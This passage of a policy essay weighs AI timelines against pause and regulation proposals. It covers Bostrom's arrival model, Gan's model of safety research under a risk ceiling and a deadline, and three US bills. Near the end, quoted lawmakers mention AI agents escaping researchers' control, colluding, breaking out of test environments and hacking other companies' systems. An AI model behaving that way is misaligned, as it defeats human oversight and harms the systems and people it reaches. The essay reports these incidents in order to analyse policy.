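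So extinction does seem to be an exception, at least for people who expect the human future to be good. It isn't much of one for people who doubt that, because they can't assume that having no more people would be a loss. Barnett's better argument is about the present. He thinks AI is very unlikely to cause extinction and that delay would hardly reduce the risk, because aircraft, lifts and anaesthesia became safer through wide use and repair, and he expects the same of AI. He would accept a year's delay if it cut the risk by ten percentage points. A commenter wondered why someone who thinks we learn by living with a technology wants it to change faster, which gives us less time to learn. Barnett and his opponents disagree mostly about what AI will do in the next few years, and evidence about that could change minds on either side, whatever their views on the distant future.

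### The same danger on different dates

In November 2025, a writer on an online forum argued that people who worry about superintelligence spend too much time on timelines. The writer said the danger is the same whether superintelligence arrives in 2 years or 40, because nobody knows how to build something smarter than us without putting everyone at risk, and we can start work on that problem today. In the writer's view, progress could stall for ten years and then resume without removing the danger. The writer thought it mattered only that superintelligence would arrive in your lifetime, and considered that almost certain.

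"In your lifetime" also sets a time limit, though a very generous one. The writer had 2080 in mind. If superintelligence were 500 years away, this argument would give a selfish reader no reason to care. A footnote extends it to the lifetimes of the people you care about, "which might include all future humans". For a reader who cares about all future humans, the argument no longer depends on a date.

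Commenters agreed about the danger but said that the right response depends heavily on timelines. For instance, the plan to leave alignment to enhanced researchers might work if superintelligence is far enough away, but is useless if it is two years away.

The writer granted that timelines matter for most technical work, and had left them out mainly to be more persuasive. Laypeople often refuse to believe that AGI is a few years away, but they easily believe it will arrive in their lifetime when they remember how recent computers are. Starting there seems sensible, because listeners who reject a forecast for 2027 may also reject the danger.

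The writer and the commenters can both be right, because whether a problem deserves attention is a separate question from how to work on it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a two-year programme of tests would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, and a fifteen-year programme of basic research would reduce it by 15. We can run only one, and neither helps unless it finishes before superintelligence arrives. If there is a 90% chance of having at least two years, the tests would reduce the risk by 4.5 points on average. The basic research would reduce it by more if the chance of having at least fifteen years is above 30%. Even if they agreed completely about how dangerous superintelligence is, Ord, whose median date is 2038, might well choose the research, while Lifland and colleagues should choose the tests.

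### A knob that nobody holds

Even a perfect forecast wouldn't be enough to choose a policy. Bostrom warns that he models the arrival of superintelligence as if someone could choose its date. But nobody fully controls the date, and the people with some control want different things. The best date may be out of reach, or the only ways of aiming for it may risk a much worse one. He therefore says that his analysis doesn't, on its own, imply any particular policy.

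The eight-month wait in his basic model, for a starting risk of 20% and 10% yearly progress, shows how much this matters. The gain from waiting is tiny, because life expectancy is about 1,120 years either way. If no government could arrange an eight-month delay and the only available tool were a twenty-year ban, using it would lower life expectancy to about 840 years. People who want only to live as long as possible should then reject the ban, even though a short wait is optimal in the model.

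Someone who cares about humanity's survival would want the ban, because it raises the chance of survival from 80% to about 96%, even if other dangers add a 0.1% risk each year. So to choose between two real policies, a person has to compare what each would do, rather than ask which direction of change they favor.

A pause can also have side effects. One that came too early and seemed pointless could make people less willing to pause later, when it would do more good. One with an exemption for national security could push AI work into the military. Governments also already affect when superhuman AI arrives through policies that have other aims. Bostrom mentions limits on chip exports, taxes on data centres and laws that make it harder to lay off workers, all of which would probably slow AI a little. Knowing whether a small delay is welcome helps in judging these policies, but nobody would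 decide a labour law on that basis alone.

### Dates and conditions

A government can decide when its own rules begin and end, by date or by condition, even if nobody can set the date when superhuman AI arrives. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force gave the developers of the most advanced models until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence instead sets two conditions, scientific consensus and public support.

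A fixed date makes a policy easy to check. If companies must hire an auditor by 1 January, everyone will be able to tell on that day whether they have. But a one-year pause ends after a year even if researchers have just discovered that the problem is worse than they thought. A policy tied to a condition, as in Bostrom's model with safety tests, can take such discoveries into account. Somebody then has to judge whether developers have met the condition, though, and nobody can say in advance how long that will take.

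Economists describe a similar choice in pollution policy. A tax fixes what polluters pay but leaves the amount of pollution uncertain, and a quota does the reverse. Gan applies this to AI. A rule that fixes how companies divide their computing power settles when new models arrive but leaves the danger uncertain, while a limit on the danger leaves the arrival dates uncertain. Most of Gan's paper is about whether a regulator can promise both safety and speed.

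### What a month of waiting buys

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything. A company divides its computing power between serving customers, capabilities research, and safety research. Most of the model's important numbers come from the AI Futures Project. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, defined as humans irreversibly losing control of AI.

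Running a powerful model is a state risk, which grows every month, and each advance to a stronger model is a step risk. Gan adds both into a cumulative hazard, *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). An *H* of 1.386 gives a 75% chance of catastrophe.

Should the company pause for a month? In the simplest version, where it later resumes exactly the path it would have followed, the hazard saved by a month of waiting is:

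*v* = *mA* − *w*

- *A* is the hazard still ahead, from now to the end of the period.
- *m* is the fraction of that hazard that a month of safety research removes.
- *w* is the exposure while waiting, meaning the danger of running the present model for another month.

At the start, *A* is 1.386, *m* is 0.086 and *w* is only about 0.002, because the first model isn't very dangerous. Waiting a month therefore reduces the danger by about 0.117. As models get stronger, *w* rises and *A* shrinks, because less of the danger lies ahead. From about month 16 of 18, pausing makes catastrophe more likely if safety research continues at its usual rate.

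The formula has the same structure as the launch thresholds of Binder and Bostrom, but it doesn't include deaths from old age. It counts time from when AI can do all the work of software engineers, so *v* is the same whether that happens in 2027 or 2077, provided the other figures still hold.

With these figures, a year's pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Gan chose the value of *m* to produce this drop, so it isn't evidence that a pause would work that well. The 40% is the AI Futures Project's guess at the risk under a regime in which outside assessors judge each company's risk and the government caps it. Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes, and most of Gan's results describe what follows if the amount is lower than we hope.

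### Promising both safety and speed

Gan's regulator promises a ceiling on danger and a deadline for new capabilities. The ceiling limits the danger in any month to about 1.6% for each of three companies, or 4.9% altogether. The deadline means each new level of capability arrives at most a year later than it would at full speed, so that a rival can't take the lead.

Without any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Even if companies spent all their computing power on safety, they would need about 17 months to bring the danger down to the ceiling. The deadline gives them 30 months (the original 18 plus 12), but they also have to develop the models in that time. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no rule can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

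If it is at least 69% as productive, both promises can be kept if companies spend the first year entirely on safety research and then develop their models at the original pace, a year late. Computing power quadruples during that year, so an eighth of it can do the work that would have taken half, and nearly all the rest can go to safety. At 69%, this plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. Customers get nothing for 30 months, so they lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. Between 57% and 69%, Gan can't say whether both promises can be kept.

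Better evidence about safety research would let a regulator achieve the same safety while losing much less value. A regulator who knew that research was at least as productive as Gan assumes could let companies learn for seven and a half months and go on serving some customers afterwards. This policy would lose 4.1% of five-year value, and the chance of catastrophe would again be about 8%. Measuring the productivity of safety research may therefore be more useful to such a regulator than another forecast of when AGI will arrive.

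The best time to pause depends on whether early lessons still apply to later models. If they all do, companies should pause at the start. If half of what they learn no longer applies by the end, and stronger models also make safety research three times as productive, they should wait until about month nine. That is closer to Bostrom's advice to reach AGI quickly and then pause. But companies may have to pause sooner, because a model could breach the ceiling before month nine and a later pause wouldn't undo the breach.

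The model also puts numbers on the choice between dates and conditions:

| Rule | If safety research is half as productive as assumed | If it achieves nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the danger in each month | the delay grows from 12 months to 25 | companies can never build the final model |
| Fix the shares of computing power | the delay is still 12 months, but the danger is greater | the same delay, and catastrophe is 5.4 percentage points likelier than at full speed |

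With fixed shares, slowing down can backfire, because people live with dangerous models for longer and learn nothing in the meantime. A limit on danger could cause a delay of two years when its supporters expect one, or more than four if research is a quarter as productive as assumed. If research achieved nothing, the limit would permanently ban the final model, even though nobody had voted for a permanent ban.

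These results depend on the generous assumptions that companies follow the rules and that assessors can measure the monthly danger, which nobody yet knows how to do. They also depend on the assumptions that the danger ends when the final model arrives, that the rival needs exactly a year to catch up whatever anyone does, and that computing power keeps growing at the same rate under regulation. The main results further assume that safety lessons from weak models protect fully against strong ones. If half of that knowledge is lost, learning first works only if research is more productive than Gan assumes.

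The ceiling is also weaker than it looks. A 4.9% monthly risk of catastrophe would add up to 77% if it lasted all 30 months. The plan does much better because the risk stays far below the ceiling most of the time.

Many people will find the starting figure of 75% too high. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%, and says that a lower figure leaves the 57% and 69% limits unchanged. But the limits stay the same because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion. If the ceiling stays where it was, both promises are easier to keep for someone who thinks the risk is lower. At a risk of 10%, they would need only about six months of safety research instead of 17, on the same assumptions.

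The model requires forecasts of what happens after AI automates software engineering, but not of when that happens. It matters whether the dangerous period lasts 18 months or ten years, and whether a rival is one year behind or five. These estimates could be badly wrong even if somebody guessed the starting date correctly.

### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, Congress had three serious bills on the most advanced AI, according to Hashim and colleagues. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating models and let the government block dangerous ones. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and has no binding federal safety standards, so the other two are better tests of whether a proposal needs a forecast.

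Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This condition works the same way in any year. If no dangerous model appears until 2076, the regulator will have spent fifty years approving safe ones, with some paperwork and delay. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (September 2026), Schiff cited present evidence that researchers were losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents", but also wrote that we are hurtling "towards AGI and the unknown". A voter who thinks AGI is a fantasy could still support approval before release because of the present evidence.

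The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally. In her office's press release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs complains of models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems", and Beyer also refers to recent incidents. The case for testing therefore rests mainly on present evidence and doesn't depend on when superhuman AI will arrive.

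The draft would also let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, limit how fast companies' models become more capable, or how many resources go into them. Hashim and colleagues think this could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. The power doesn't depend on a date, because CAISI could leave it unused until it was necessary. But to choose a limit, CAISI would have to estimate how quickly safety research can keep up, which Gan says nobody knows. Companies could get ahead of their own safety work if the limit were too high, or lose time and possibly their lead if it were too low.

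| Provision | Date or condition | Forecast it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before release (MONITOR) | condition | none |
| Testing before internal or external use (SAFE AI) | condition | none |
| Limits on the growth of capabilities (SAFE AI) | a limit that CAISI sets | how fast AI and safety research will progress |
| Eighteen months before most measures begin (SAFE AI) | date | that the worst danger is further away than that |

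The last row comes from what Hashim and colleagues call the bill's biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take eighteen months to start. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028. That delay would hardly matter if superhuman AI were fifty years away, and it would give the government time to hire evaluators and write good tests. If Lifland and colleagues are right, AI will have replaced the best human AI researchers before those evaluators start work. Until the evaluators started, the public would depend on the Secretary noticing the danger in time.
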